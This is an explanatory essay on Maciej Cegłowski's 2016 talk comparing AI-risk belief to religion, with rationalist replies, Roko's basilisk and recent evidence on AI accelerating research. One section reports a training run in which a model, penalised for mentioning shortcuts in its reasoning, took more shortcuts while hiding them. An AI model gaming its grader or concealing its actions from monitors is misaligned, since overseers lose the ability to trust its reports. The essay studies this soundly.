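# Maciej Cegłowski on AI risk as a secular religion, and the rationalists' replies

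## Who is Maciej Cegłowski, and whom was he criticising?

Maciej Cegłowski is a Polish-American web developer, essayist and critic of the technology industry. In October 2016 he gave a conference talk called "Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People". A superintelligence is a hypothetical mind that far exceeds human ability in virtually every domain, and by 2016 a number of philosophers, programmers and investors feared that somebody would build one and that it would destroy humanity. Cegłowski first discussed the arguments for this fear, which he thought were weak. He then criticised the people who held it, saying that their belief was "a form of religion" and was harming them and the industry they ran.

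### Pinboard and surveillance

Cegłowski worked as a programmer at Yahoo and elsewhere before he started Pinboard, a paid bookmarking site, in 2009. He still runs it alone. He reports 12,000 active users and a profit every year since launch on his CV page. In 2017 he paid $35,000 for Delicious, a once-famous competitor that had cost Yahoo $21 million.

The business is also part of his politics. In his *Opening Statement to the Senate Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs Committee* (2019), at a hearing on privacy, he told the senators that he charges 11 dollars a year for a useful service, and that Silicon Valley considers this an "extremely exotic business model". Most of the industry makes its money by collecting data about its users. He had explained how that works in *Build a Better Monster* (2017), a talk he gave in Philadelphia and published on his website, Idle Words. He said that companies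 want data to target advertisements and to train machine-learning systems, and that the resulting products, such as home microphones, collect still more data. By his figures, Google and Facebook controlled about 65% of an online advertising market worth $60 billion in 2015. He was less worried about the advertisements than about what a government might one day do with the records. In November 2016, within weeks of the superintelligence talk, he founded Tech Solidarity, a group for organising technology workers, and he later trained about 40 congressional campaigns in computer security.

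His complaint about AI risk grew out of this work. In June 2016 he gave a ten-minute talk, *The Moral Economy of Tech* (Idle Words, 2016), to social scientists in Berkeley, on a panel that included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who takes the danger from advanced AI seriously. Cegłowski told them that programmers spend their formative years with systems that other people designed and that can always be understood eventually, so they come to think they can work out any system from first principles. They also get used to being in control. He traced both the worry about superintelligence and Elon Musk's apparent belief that we live in a computer simulation to that habit, because he thought nothing could be worse for a programmer than to be part of somebody else's program. He called these "fake problems" and said that the industry was creating real ones while it worried about them. He had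 in mind surveillance, which a democratic majority might use against a minority it despised.

Four months before the better-known talk, Cegłowski already had a psychological account of why programmers fear AI and a view of what that fear distracts them from. His account did not yet include the comparison with religion.

### The talk in Zagreb

Cegłowski made his criticism in a 45-minute talk on 29 October 2016 at Web Camp Zagreb, a conference for web developers. The full text is on his website, Idle Words, as *Superintelligence* (2016). He began with the physicists at Los Alamos, who had to ask in 1945 whether an atomic test might set the atmosphere on fire. They could calculate the answer because they understood the nuclear reactions fairly well. Near the end, he said that worrying about superintelligence is like those physicists thinking only about the atmosphere and forgetting that they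 were also making nuclear weapons.

His main opponent was Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, whose book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. (Cegłowski dates it a year late.) By Cegłowski's account, Bostrom's argument needs six premises. First, thinking minds exist, so minds are possible. Second, the brain is ordinary matter, so electronics could in principle do what it does. Third, many kinds of mind are possible besides ours, and no law of physics caps intelligence at the human level. Fourth, computers can still become far smaller and faster. Fifth, an artificial mind would run at the speed of electronics and would not need years of schooling each time it moved to a better design. Sixth, whatever such a mind wanted, it would want to improve itself. If all six are true, a machine that can design its own successor without human help will do so again and again, very quickly, until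 it reaches some natural limit that may lie far above human intelligence. Nothing in the process makes it care about people. In the stock illustration, a computer that manages a paperclip factory turns the universe into paperclips, human bodies included, without malice. On this view, the only protection is to give the machine the right values, in a form that survives thousands of rounds of self-improvement.

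Cegłowski retold this with a joke-telling robot that becomes so funny over a weekend that humanity dies laughing. He admitted this was a caricature; he wanted to "vaccinate" his listeners against the argument.

He then offered two ways of judging a strange claim. Taking the inside view means examining the arguments and evidence for it, while taking the outside view means looking at the record of similar claims and the people who make them. He gave the example of robed visitors who say a UFO is coming and have an answer to every question. You may end up convinced if you take the inside view, but if you take the outside view, you notice the robes, the beads and the remote compound, and you shut the door. Everything he said about religion belongs to the outside view, and he meant it to matter even to listeners who could find no flaw in Bostrom's premises.

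### The people he names

Cegłowski gives Bostrom by far the most attention. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the self-taught AI theorist whose essays gave rise to the rationalist movement, appears once, when Cegłowski quotes his definition of "coherent extrapolated volition", a proposal that an AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. Cegłowski then tells the audience, "Now go write the code." He mentions Stephen Hawking and Musk as famous people whom the argument has persuaded, and describes Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, as a Google employee "who believes he will never die". His "favorite example" of what he calls AI cosplay, in which believers behave as they imagine a superintelligent AI would, is Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator and later became chief executive of OpenAI.

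Cegłowski cites Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and one of the most widely read rationalist bloggers, with approval. Alexander had written that as a young man he found every crackpot history convincing until he read the rebuttal, which he then found equally convincing. Since the histories contradicted one another, he concluded that he should not trust his own sense of being persuaded. Cegłowski uses this to introduce the outside view, without mentioning that Alexander belongs to the community Cegłowski is about to criticise. So at least some rationalists had thought about the danger of being persuaded by bad arguments before Cegłowski pointed it out.

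The rationalist community comes up only near the end of the talk. Cegłowski says he has seen people in "the so-called rationalist community" refer to those they think ineffective as Non Player Characters, a video game term for background figures. He also calls the self-professed rationalists the craziest people in his industry. He does not name LessWrong, the website where the community took shape, or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, which Yudkowsky founded and which published the main reply to the talk. He also does not mention Roko's basilisk, the 2010 thought experiment about a future AI that punishes people who failed to help create it.

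### Rationalists, effective altruists and executives

The rationalists are people who gathered around LessWrong and Yudkowsky's writing on reasoning and AI. According to the encyclopedia article *Rationalist community*, they first came to prominence in the San Francisco Bay Area, and they try to avoid cognitive biases, which are systematic errors in human judgement. They use "rationality" to mean both forming true beliefs and acting effectively. Their common interests include probability, transhumanism (the hope of using technology to overcome human limits, including death), effective altruism and the risk of human extinction from AI. The group has vague boundaries, and some people at its edges call themselves "rationalist-adjacent" or "post-rationalist".

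Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. *Effective Altruism* (2020), by a blogger who had spent ten years in the New Atheist movement and kept a distance from the rationalists, calls it the rationalists' philanthropic spinoff and a better legacy than New Atheism left. The movement also had roots among Oxford philosophers and charity evaluators, so "spinoff" is a little too simple. But the two groups share members, habits of mind and much of their vocabulary, and the early effective altruists considered "rational altruism" as a name. They differ mainly in purpose. A rationalist may care most about thinking clearly and give nothing to charity, while many effective altruists give to malaria prevention and have little interest in AI.

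Cegłowski never names effective altruism in the Zagreb text or in the Berkeley remarks that preceded it, but one passage comes close. If trillions of future lives are at stake, he says, then AI research is more important than malaria, starving children or war, and he objects to the trick of multiplying enormous numbers by tiny probabilities. This objection applies to some effective altruists, who do reason this way about the far future, but hardly to those who buy mosquito nets. Citable remarks by Cegłowski on the movement by name are hard to find, so a critic who uses the talk against effective altruism as a whole is extending his argument.

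The investors and executives are another group. Rationalists and effective altruists mostly write, argue, donate and work for research groups. Musk and Altman had companies and capital, and much of what Cegłowski finds frightening requires both, such as assigning teams to reinvent cities, working behind the scenes to swing an election, and putting microphones in people's homes. The groups also disagree about the future. Kurzweil looks forward to the machines that Yudkowsky and Bostrom warn about. Cegłowski treats them all as one culture because they share the premise that a godlike machine is possible and that its arrival would decide everything. That is a fair enough description of their ideas, but it is much weaker as evidence about their conduct. We can learn little about how a MIRI researcher behaves from what Altman did at Y Combinator, and the talk's one direct observation of rationalists,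 the remark about Non Player Characters, is an anecdote with no source.

### The comparison before 2016

Cegłowski told his audience that others had already called belief in the Singularity the "nerd Apocalypse", and he agreed with them. The Singularity is a predicted point at which machines surpass human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularised the word with a 1993 essay that forecast superhuman intelligence within thirty years and the end of the human era soon afterwards. Vinge presented this as a forecast about technology, but other people soon saw a resemblance to religious stories of the apocalypse.

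Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made the academic version of the case in his 2008 article "Apocalyptic AI". He studied popular books by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, who he said imagine a "fantastic paradise" of robotics and AI (quoted in Thelot 2026, *The AI Apocalypse*). Thelot places such books in the tradition of millenarianism, the belief that the world will soon be completely transformed, usually after a catastrophe. In 2010, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier called the Singularity "an apocalyptic idea" in his book *You Are Not a Gadget*. In an extract from the bookseller Powell's, *an apocalypse of self-abdication*, Lanier traces the idea from the mathematician John von Neumann through Vinge and Kurzweil, under a heading about what to do when "the Techies Are Crazier Than the Luddites".

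The Singularity is jokingly called "the rapture of the nerds", after the Christian belief that the faithful will be taken up to heaven at the end of the world. Cory Doctorow and Charles Stross used the phrase as the title of a comic novel in 2012. Doctorow had also written an essay describing the Singularity as a spiritual belief that people mistake for science. He mentioned both the novel and the essay in December 2016, when he recommended Cegłowski's Zagreb talk to Boing Boing readers.

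Cegłowski himself had reached this view by September 2014, when he gave a talk that he later expanded as Idle Words' *Web Design*. He described three visions of the web: to connect people, knowledge and cats; to fix the world with software; and to become immortal beings in a paradise of our own making, which he called "the insane vision". He said believers in the third vision thought humanity was walking a tightrope between extinction and immortality, and he warned that "messianic thinking and apocalyptic Utopianism" could lead rich people to do dangerous things with their money. His examples were Kurzweil and Musk, and he did not yet mention the rationalists. He was confident partly because he thought progress in AI was "slow and linear", which the following decade proved wrong.

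Geraci had written about people who looked forward to the world AI would bring. In Zagreb, Cegłowski applied the comparison with religion mainly to people who feared that world and considered themselves sober about it. This was harder to argue, because someone who expects AI to kill them lacks the obvious motive for belief that someone who expects to live forever has. Cegłowski therefore had to argue that fear can meet a religious need as well as hope does.

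### His position now

In the years after his Zagreb talk, he returned to the subjects of surveillance and the very rich. In a Berlin talk, *Notes From An Emergency* (2017), he listed what technology billionaires were spending on life extension, including $370 million from Larry Ellison of Oracle, and said they were eager to make death "an opt-out experience". More recently he has written mostly about space, arguing against sending people to Mars and doubting NASA's plans for the Moon.

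His only recent statement on AI that is easy to find is on his CV page, as it stood in November 2026. He says there that he is looking for work on the "social and civilizational consequences of AI", with organisations that accept the "transformative nature of the technology" but are unhappy that people are debating it in such "cramped terms". He also says he uses AI tools to test and extend Pinboard. He still lists the Zagreb talk among his highlights, though he misdates it to 2015. He doesn't mention religion in describing the talk, which he calls a critique of "hard takeoff" scenarios, in which a machine goes very suddenly from human level to far beyond it.

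The word "transformative" does not show that Cegłowski has changed his mind, because he had already told the Zagreb audience in 2016 that machine intelligence was a "world-changing technology" with effects that nobody could predict. He ended that talk by asking them to think about the ethics of AI as it exists. He rejected the idea of a sudden takeover by a machine god, and he does not retract that on the CV page. Still, a few lines written for employers are weak evidence either way. He does not say whose terms he finds cramped, or whether ten years of progress have changed his estimate of the danger.

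Other people have kept the talk in circulation and updated its vocabulary. In June 2026, Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* presented it to a new audience as an attack on "AI doomerism", whereas Cegłowski's own word in 2016 was "alarmism".

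## In what sense does he call AI risk a religion?

Cegłowski came to the comparison with religion through his own gullibility. In his twenties he lived in Vermont, and on the long drive home from the airport he used to listen to Art Bell, a late-night radio host who interviewed conspiracy theorists. Some nights he pulled over under a streetlight, convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him. In the text on Idle Words, he says that AI scenarios give him the same feeling. He thought many of the people who believed them were "freakishly smart", and he wondered whether very smart minds were vulnerable to "religious conversion about AI risk".

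### The visitors and the essay

Cegłowski's example of the robed visitors at the door follows the same reasoning. He supposes that you question them for an hour and never find a mistake in their case for the UFO. He still thinks their appearance and the creepy way they speak in unison are enough for you to conclude that they belong to a cult. The visitors also have a brilliant argument for ignoring such impressions, but he considers it part of the inside view and rejects it too.

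The example is meant to show that it can be reasonable to reject an argument you cannot answer. Cegłowski supported this point with Scott Alexander's *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013). Alexander starts with a friend in business who complained that he couldn't hire people who would accept the conclusion of a valid argument. Alexander agreed for a few hours, then decided that this was a terrible thing to want. He changed his mind because he remembered reading crackpot history when he was young, including Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around cosmic catastrophes.

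Alexander argues that if a false argument would convince you just as often as a true one, then feeling convinced is no evidence either way. If you gave a new theory of the Bronze Age a 1% chance before you heard the case for it, you should still give it 1% after an hour of excellent argument.

This supports Cegłowski less than he suggests. Alexander concluded that he was gullible "in the field of ancient history" and said he still trusted his own reason in most other cases, but Cegłowski reports him as concluding that he could not trust his judgement. Alexander could also defer to professors of archaeology. In 2016 there was no settled expert opinion on superintelligence to defer to, and Stuart Russell, who had sat on Cegłowski's panel in Berkeley that June, was one of the worried experts.

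Other parts of the essay support Cegłowski more than he acknowledges. Alexander suspected that a sufficiently smart engineer has never been misled by an argument too sophisticated for him, and so has never learned to be careful. This is very close to Cegłowski's "idea that eats smart people." Alexander also praised the smartest people he knew for refusing to live by Bostrom's simulation argument or by Pascal's Mugging, a puzzle in which a stranger demands your money and promises a reward so large that even a tiny chance he is honest seems to justify paying. But Cegłowski leaves out that Alexander was glad some people never become this cautious, because only they can discover that something everybody believes is wrong.

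Alexander never mentions the danger from AI, but one of his first commenters used AI as an example of a strange subject that an outsider can check. She had been confused about it, so she read papers and textbooks and talked to friends who were AI researchers until she was sure enough to get on with her life. Cegłowski's householder doesn't have this option and can only convert or shut the door.

### A god that believers build

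Cegłowski calls the belief "a clever hack" because it lets even a committed atheist reach the comforts of faith. The AI believer starts with computers rather than a belief in God, and imagines building something "functionally identical with God". In his account, the machine is omnipotent and omniscient. It is benevolent if the programmers did their work properly, and if they didn't, it is the Devil and we are at its mercy. Believers say everybody has to act immediately because the fate of the world is at stake, and he adds that they "need money".

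The choice between God and the Devil is how he fits fearful people into the comparison. Someone who dreads the machine usually also thinks that a well-made one would abolish death, so the dread comes with a hope attached. He counts four routes to immortality:

1. A kind AI invents medical nanotechnology, and your body stays young forever.
2. It scans brains, including those of the dead and the frozen, and the people live on in a computer.
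3. It rebuilds a dead person from other people's memories, video and records. If nobody remembers enough, it starts from the person's DNA and grows them again in a simulation of their life.
4. We already live in a simulation, and whoever runs it has kept backups and agrees to restore them.

What other belief system, he asks, offers "four different flavors of scientifically proven immortality"? (He expected a simulation of his own father to be disappointed in him whatever he did.)

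Immortality is the strongest item on his list, since victory over death is a central hope of many religions and not a normal feature of engineering forecasts. The others are weaker. People who want to build flood defences also say that their work is urgent and needs money. Calling the machine "omnipotent" goes further than Bostrom's claim, because in Cegłowski's own summary it improves only until it hits a natural limit. The machine also differs from a god in that it did not create the world and the people who fear it don't pray to it.

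### Why he says the simulation argument is magic

The last of the four routes depends on the simulation argument. Cegłowski explains it with a historian who lives after the Singularity and wants to know what would have happened if Hitler had captured Moscow in 1941. The historian simulates the war on a hypercomputer in such detail that the simulated people are conscious, so the university's ethics board forbids switching the simulation off. The simulated people eventually invent computers and start simulations of their own, and this repeats until the original machine runs out of capacity.

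Suppose one real world contains 999 simulated ones with similar populations, and nobody can tell which kind they live in. Then your chance of living in the real one is 1 in 1,000. According to Cegłowski, Musk puts the odds against living in the real world at a billion to one.

Cegłowski says that anyone who believes we live in a simulation believes in magic. People in a simulation would know nothing about the rules of the world running it, where even arithmetic might be different. The dead could rise if the system administrator had kept the right backups, and anyone who could contact the administrator would have a "hotline to God".

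He is right that such an administrator would have the powers that religions give to a creator. But his point about the world above is a stronger objection to the argument than the word "magic". If we know nothing about that world, we can't assume that it has computers, historians or ethics boards, so we have no basis for counting simulations. Bostrom's 2003 version is more careful than the one in the talk. He concluded that at least one of three things is true: almost all civilisations die out before they can run such simulations, almost all that could run them choose not to, or we almost certainly live in one.

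A person can reject all of this and still think that a machine might kill everyone. Cegłowski says only that people who believe in powerful AI are "likely" to believe in the simulation too. He knew of one rich American who had hired two programmers to try to hack the simulation. Alexander, who knew many more believers in powerful AI than Cegłowski did, had never met anyone who fully accepted the argument and lived accordingly.

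### Huge numbers and communist promises

Cegłowski says, "Enormous numbers multiplied by tiny probabilities are the hallmark of AI alarmism." He quotes a passage in which Bostrom represents the happiness of a whole life as a teardrop of joy, and calculates that the tears of all possible future people could fill the Earth's oceans every second for a hundred billion billion millennia. Cegłowski thinks this is a lot of responsibility to give a twenty-year-old developer.

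A made-up case shows how the multiplication works. A donor has a million dollars, which would save 200 lives if spent on mosquito nets. An AI research group says that the same money would raise humanity's chance of survival by one in a trillion, and that 10 quadrillion people will live in the future if humanity survives. The expected benefit is

$$10^{16} \times 10^{-12} = 10^{4}$$

or 10,000 lives, so the research beats the nets by fifty to one. But nobody has measured that one in a trillion. If the true figure is one in a quadrillion, the expected benefit falls to 10 lives and the nets win by twenty to one. No experiment could tell these two probabilities apart, and the research group can always reply with a larger future population.

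This is a good objection, and the people he was criticising knew it well as Pascal's Mugging, a name Yudkowsky coined in 2007. But it works only against those who think the danger is very improbable. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% does not need to appeal to trillions of future lives, because a tenth of the eight billion people alive now is 800 million expected deaths.

Cegłowski had heard this kind of reasoning before. Under communism, he says, the authorities used "the same exact arguments" to explain why everything was always broken. They had to fix the world first, and then happiness would trickle down to everyday life. He saw the same excuse in California, which by his account had the highest poverty rate in the United States while the rich industry next door did nothing about it. In both cases, people put up with present failures for the sake of a future that is too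 large to argue with and too distant to check. The complaint is fair, but communist governments were officially atheist, so what he dislikes here is not unique to religion.

### What scholars mean by religion

Almost everything on Cegłowski's list is a belief, and scholars disagree about whether beliefs are enough to make a religion. In 1871 the anthropologist E. B. Tylor defined religion as belief in spiritual beings. Fear of AI does not fit that definition, because the feared machine is a physical object. In 1912 the sociologist Émile Durkheim defined religion as beliefs and practices, concerned with sacred things, that unite people in a moral community. Applying his definition would require looking at what AI believers do together, which Cegłowski says little about. His phrase "functionally identical" suggests a looser definition, in which anything that serves the functions of a religion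 counts as one. But nationalism may then count too, which makes the label much less informative.

Beth Singler, who studies digital religion at the University of Zurich, applies the word "religion" to AI without meaning it as an accusation. She told the interviewer Louis Brickell, in *Why AI Can't Escape Religion*, that religion "should not be a dirty word". In her view, people who talk about AI resist the word because they regard religion as an irrational leftover from an earlier stage of civilisation and are uneasy about its prayers, icons and rules of behaviour. She thinks they therefore miss the collective and material side of their own discussions, along with thousands of years of thought about the same questions. Cegłowski shares the low opinion of religion that she describes, since his comparison works as a criticism only if he and his audience take "religion" to mean something a sensible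 person should have outgrown.

Geraci, who wrote about "Apocalyptic AI" in 2008, likewise traced where certain hopes came from. Showing that Kurzweil and Moravec inherited the form of their paradise from Jewish and Christian writers does not show that their forecasts are wrong.

Thelot does take that further step. She finds a pattern in most millenarian stories: a corrupt present, a prophecy, a period of trials, a moment when humanity's survival is in doubt, a rescue, and finally utopia. She fits AI into it, with mass unemployment as the trials and the alignment researcher as the rescuer, and infers that the warnings are "of less concern in the making of policy". But one of her examples of a rescue is scientists working out at the last second how to divert an asteroid. A warning from an astronomer who had really seen an asteroid coming would also fit most of the pattern, and it would be a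 mistake to ignore it.

### Four claims in one

When Cegłowski calls AI risk a religion, he claims that the belief resembles a religion, that people hold it because it meets a religious need, that the resemblance is a reason to doubt it, and that holding it does harm. Any of these four claims could be true while the others are false.

Cegłowski makes a reasonable case that AI risk resembles a religion. To make it properly, he would need to define religion and also look for features that don't fit. He only lists similarities, but Geraci and Thelot found much the same resemblance using more careful methods.

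The claim about religious need is psychological, so it calls for evidence about people, such as whether they take up the belief after a bereavement or after losing an older faith, and whether those who fear death most believe it most firmly. Cegłowski says that the arguments are hard to uproot because they appeal to religious instincts, but he cites no surveys or interviews and gives no example of a believer who ignored contrary evidence. He offers instead his own experience with the radio and the four kinds of immortality. He had also given a simpler explanation in Berkeley four months earlier, that programmers are used to working everything out from first principles. Anyone mainly looking for comfort would surely prefer Kurzweil, who expects to live forever, to Yudkowsky.

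The resemblance is a reason for doubt only if sound warnings share these features less often than false ones do. Alexander's reasoning about convincing arguments also applies here. Suppose 90% of false alarms about the end of the world come with urgency and a request for money. If 90% of sound warnings do too, you learn nothing from noticing these features. If only 30% of sound warnings do, the odds that this one is sound fall to a third of what they were. Cegłowski gives no record of past warnings, only an imaginary cult. Thelot comes closer with a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predicted apocalypses, which is a discouraging history. However, most of those predictions come from religious traditions, and the list could not include a correct prediction of human extinction because nobody would be left to add it.

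Testing the claim that belief in AI risk does harm would require comparing believers with similar people in similar jobs who do not share the belief. Cegłowski instead offers anecdotes about the conduct of rich men in Silicon Valley, and argues that anyone who expects AI to come from more data will want more surveillance. Even if he is right about all of this, superintelligence could still be coming. The physicists at Los Alamos understood fission correctly, and the bomb they built was still harmful. Yet Cegłowski treats the harm as a reason not to believe when he says that the unpleasantness of AI alarmism "should make us hesitate to take it seriously".

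### "Completely inaccessible to experiment"

One of his easier claims to check is that AI risk is "string theory for computer programmers", fun to think about but "completely inaccessible to experiment given our current technology". The phrase "given our current technology" limits the claim to 2016, and even then it was a little too strong. Four months earlier, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by researchers from Google, OpenAI and elsewhere, had proposed experiments on small learning systems that cheat or cause accidents. But nobody in 2016 could observe an AI system doing AI research, which the whole story of runaway self-improvement depends on.

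OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents finish research tasks without human help. In October, the agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI warned that some of the improvement may come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate. The researchers still complained about the agents' judgement and about "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026).

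The evidence conflicts on whether AI is speeding up AI research as a whole, rather than just completing individual tasks. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found Anthropic's models improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It thought AI assistance probably explained most of this, though it had no controlled experiment. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already passed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), however, reports "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research. Google adds that humans remain involved even where parts of the work are becoming automatic.

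The other result concerns deception, or at least omission. Current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to monitor them. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts, meaning ways to get a good grade without doing the task as intended, was accidentally applied to this reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's full report. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took but did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed about as frequent, which suggests that the penalty caused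 the change.

This was a small run that produced no released model, and a model that leaves a shortcut out of its notes falls far short of Bostrom's machine, which hides its intentions until it can kill everyone. But people once had no way to test the worry that training might teach a system to conceal what it does instead of to stop doing it. Google tested a modest version of that worry and measured the result.

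The comparison with string theory no longer holds for two important parts of the argument, AI that helps to build AI and AI that conceals what it is doing. Neither result shows that improvement will accelerate out of control, or that a superintelligence would want to destroy us. Most of the charge that AI risk is a religion also still stands, since people can hold a well-supported belief for religious reasons and behave badly because of it. But the results weaken the claim that the resemblance to religion is a reason for doubt, because judging a belief by how religious its believers seem makes most sense when there is no other evidence, and now there is some.

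Alexander probably would not have expected measurements to end the argument. When a commenter told him in 2013 to test arguments against reality, he replied that this was "exactly the problem", because people can usually choose which studies to trust and how to read them. In a recent example, Cotra and Google looked at different companies and reached opposite conclusions about how much AI is speeding up research.

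## What do Roko's basilisk and Bay Area culture add to the charge?

Cegłowski never mentions Roko's basilisk in the published text of his talk, and any remark he made about it elsewhere is hard to find. His readers made the connection. MetaFilter, a community weblog, named its December 2016 thread about the talk after the basilisk, and Boing Boing said that same month that the talk was about the fear of "superintelligent basilisks". A basilisk is a legendary reptile that kills with a glance. David Langford used the word in a 1988 science-fiction story for an image that destroys the mind of anyone who sees it, and LessWrong users later applied it to ideas that harm people who just think about them. Cegłowski came close to this meaning when he asked whether superintelligence was "just a memetic hazard", but he was worried about what the belief does to people and said nothing about a machine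 that punishes them.

### How the threat works

Roko, a LessWrong user, posted his argument in July 2010. He imagined a well-meaning AI that wants to prevent human extinction. The sooner it exists, the more good it can do, so it would like people today to pay for its development. It can't contact us, but we can try to predict what it will do. If we predict that it will punish everyone who knew about the danger of extinction and didn't give all their spare income to prevent it, we have a reason to give. Roko therefore thought the AI might commit itself to punishing those people.

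Many of the people concerned will be dead by then, so the machine would have to build simulated copies of them from surviving records and torture those. The threat frightens you only if you think that what happens to your copy happens to you. The same idea is the third of Cegłowski's four routes to immortality. The threat also can't influence anyone who has never thought about it, so reading the argument is supposed to put you in danger. The MetaFilter thread *posting such things on an Internet forum could cause incalculable harm* (2014) passed on a claim that some LessWrong posters were working out how to erase the evidence of their lives so that no AI could reconstruct them.

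The idea that a future machine could influence us comes from decision theory, the study of rational choice. Suppose two players must each cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get $10 each, and if both defect, they get $1 each. If only one defects, that player gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Whatever the other player does, you earn more by defecting, so under causal decision theory, the most widely held theory, you should defect. But if the other player is an exact copy of you, you will both make the same choice and get either $10 or $1 each. Cooperating then looks better, even though your choice doesn't cause your copy's. Yudkowsky had invented a "timeless" decision theory under which you cooperate in such cases. Roko applied it to threats, reasoning that if you understand the machine well enough to predict it, your choice and the machine's are linked in the same way, even if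 they are decades apart.

The obvious objection is that by the time the machine exists, people have already given their money or kept it. Torturing the copies would use up computing power without changing what anyone did, so the machine would be better off not carrying out the threat.

On Reddit in 2014, Yudkowsky explained why he thought his own theory could not make the threat work. Linked choices require each side to know a great deal about how the other decides, and he said nobody on Earth knew enough about a future AI to be blackmailed by it, even if they were trying. Without that knowledge, you would worry just as much whether or not the machine was really going to torture anyone, so it would do better to save the computing power. He had also argued in 2010 that people should ignore such threats, since a blackmailer gains nothing by threatening someone who will never give in, though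 he admitted then that he could not yet prove this formally.

### The ban and the rumours

Yudkowsky's first response was much less calm. He called Roko an idiot, wrote part of his reply in capital letters, deleted the post and banned the subject. Roko had mentioned one person at the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, who was having "terrible nightmares" about the idea. The ban lasted five years, until 2015, according to the encyclopedia article *Roko's basilisk*. The ban made the basilisk famous, because people who would never have read a dense post about decision theory were curious about an idea LessWrong had forbidden.

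Yudkowsky later said he had "very foolishly yelled" at Roko. By his account, he never believed Roko's version of the argument. He said he was shocked that Roko would post on the public internet an idea that Roko himself thought would get its readers tortured. He was also afraid that a repaired version might work, and he saw no benefit in anyone reading about it.

Rob Bensinger of MIRI did not think this excused the ban. In *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko’s basilisk*, he wrote that if Yudkowsky thought somebody might repair the argument, he should not have made a public example of Roko, and if he didn't think so, banning the subject was a poor way to teach people about dangerous information. But Bensinger mainly wanted to correct the critics. He said that LessWrong users had promptly rejected Roko's argument, and that a post on a site where almost anyone could publish did not represent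 other users' views. In 2014 the journalist David Auerbach had written in Slate that LessWrong users were "freaked out" by the basilisk, without establishing how many, if any, believed in it. The ban had made such mistakes more likely because it kept users from explaining what they thought.

Roko was arguing against coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's plan for a well-meaning AI, because he thought an AI built that way might torture people. Popular accounts also get this backwards, describing him as telling people to donate or be tortured. When a commenter said that such threats would bring a mob to the institute's gates, Roko replied that he was "on the side of the mob with pitchforks". Bensinger noted that the sites that describe the basilisk as a fundraising tool never cite anyone who used it that way.

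RationalWiki, a sceptics' encyclopedia that did much to spread the story, has a fair answer to part of this. Its article *Roko's basilisk* says that Yudkowsky and LessWrong "advocate almost all of the premises" behind the argument. Many LessWrong users did take timeless decision theory and simulated copies seriously. But they rejected a premise the argument depends on, that the machine would carry out its threat.

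Bensinger was defending his employer, but the critics he answered named no believers, and the basilisk is poor evidence that rationalists fear a vengeful machine god. It better fits another of Cegłowski's complaints, that people in this field win credit for following a train of thought "all the way to the last station". Roko did so, at least one person lost sleep over it, and the founder of a site about clear thinking treated an argument he considered wrong as an emergency.

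### Pascal's wager and AI hell

RationalWiki calls the basilisk a futurist version of Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal argued that you should believe in God even if you doubt he exists, because you might gain infinite happiness and can lose only a little pleasure on Earth. The basilisk also combines a small probability with an enormous stake. Both arguments have the same weakness, since some other god might punish you for choosing this one, and a rival AI could just as well torture the people who did donate. One commenter under Bensinger's post suggested striking a better bargain by threatening to build a paperclip-maximising AI unless the basilisk went out of its way to please him.

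However, the basilisk can exist only if people build it, whereas the existence of Pascal's God doesn't depend on what people do. If everybody ignored the basilisk's threat, nobody would have anything to fear. Pascal also wanted to persuade his readers to believe in God, while Roko wanted his readers to change the AI's design.

Greg Epstein, the humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, prefers to compare the basilisk with hell. In *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, adapted from his book *Tech Agnostic*, he calls it "AI hell" and extends the comparison to the need to convert every nonbeliever. (He dates Roko's post a year late.) The likeness is real, because the machine tortures people forever for hearing the message and ignoring it. Epstein's comparison adds to the charge, since Cegłowski's list of religious features includes a Devil but no punishment for unbelief.

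Epstein wrongly treats the basilisk as a belief community, and a more influential one than Way of the Future, a church for worshipping AI. The engineer Anthony Levandowski set up the church with the proper tax paperwork, closed it in 2021 and announced it again in 2023, claiming that a "couple thousand people" were joining him. Levandowski professed his faith in public, but Epstein names nobody who professes faith in the basilisk. Epstein is also wrong about the need for converts, since a believer who cared about other people would try to keep them from hearing about the basilisk.

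### Batman and the checklist

Cegłowski's own evidence about the culture comes mostly from its wealthy members. He says people who expect a superintelligence to take over the world use that expectation to justify taking over first, so they can fix the world before AI breaks it. He calls this megalomania. He quotes Joi Ito, then head of the MIT Media Lab, who had told President Obama that a "predominantly male gang of kids" was building AI and that many of them hoped it would spare them "the messy stuff like politics and society". Cegłowski thinks the result is a comic-book ethics in which a few lone heroes save the world with technology. He says his industry is full of "rich dudes who think they are Batman" and that nobody wants a supporting role.

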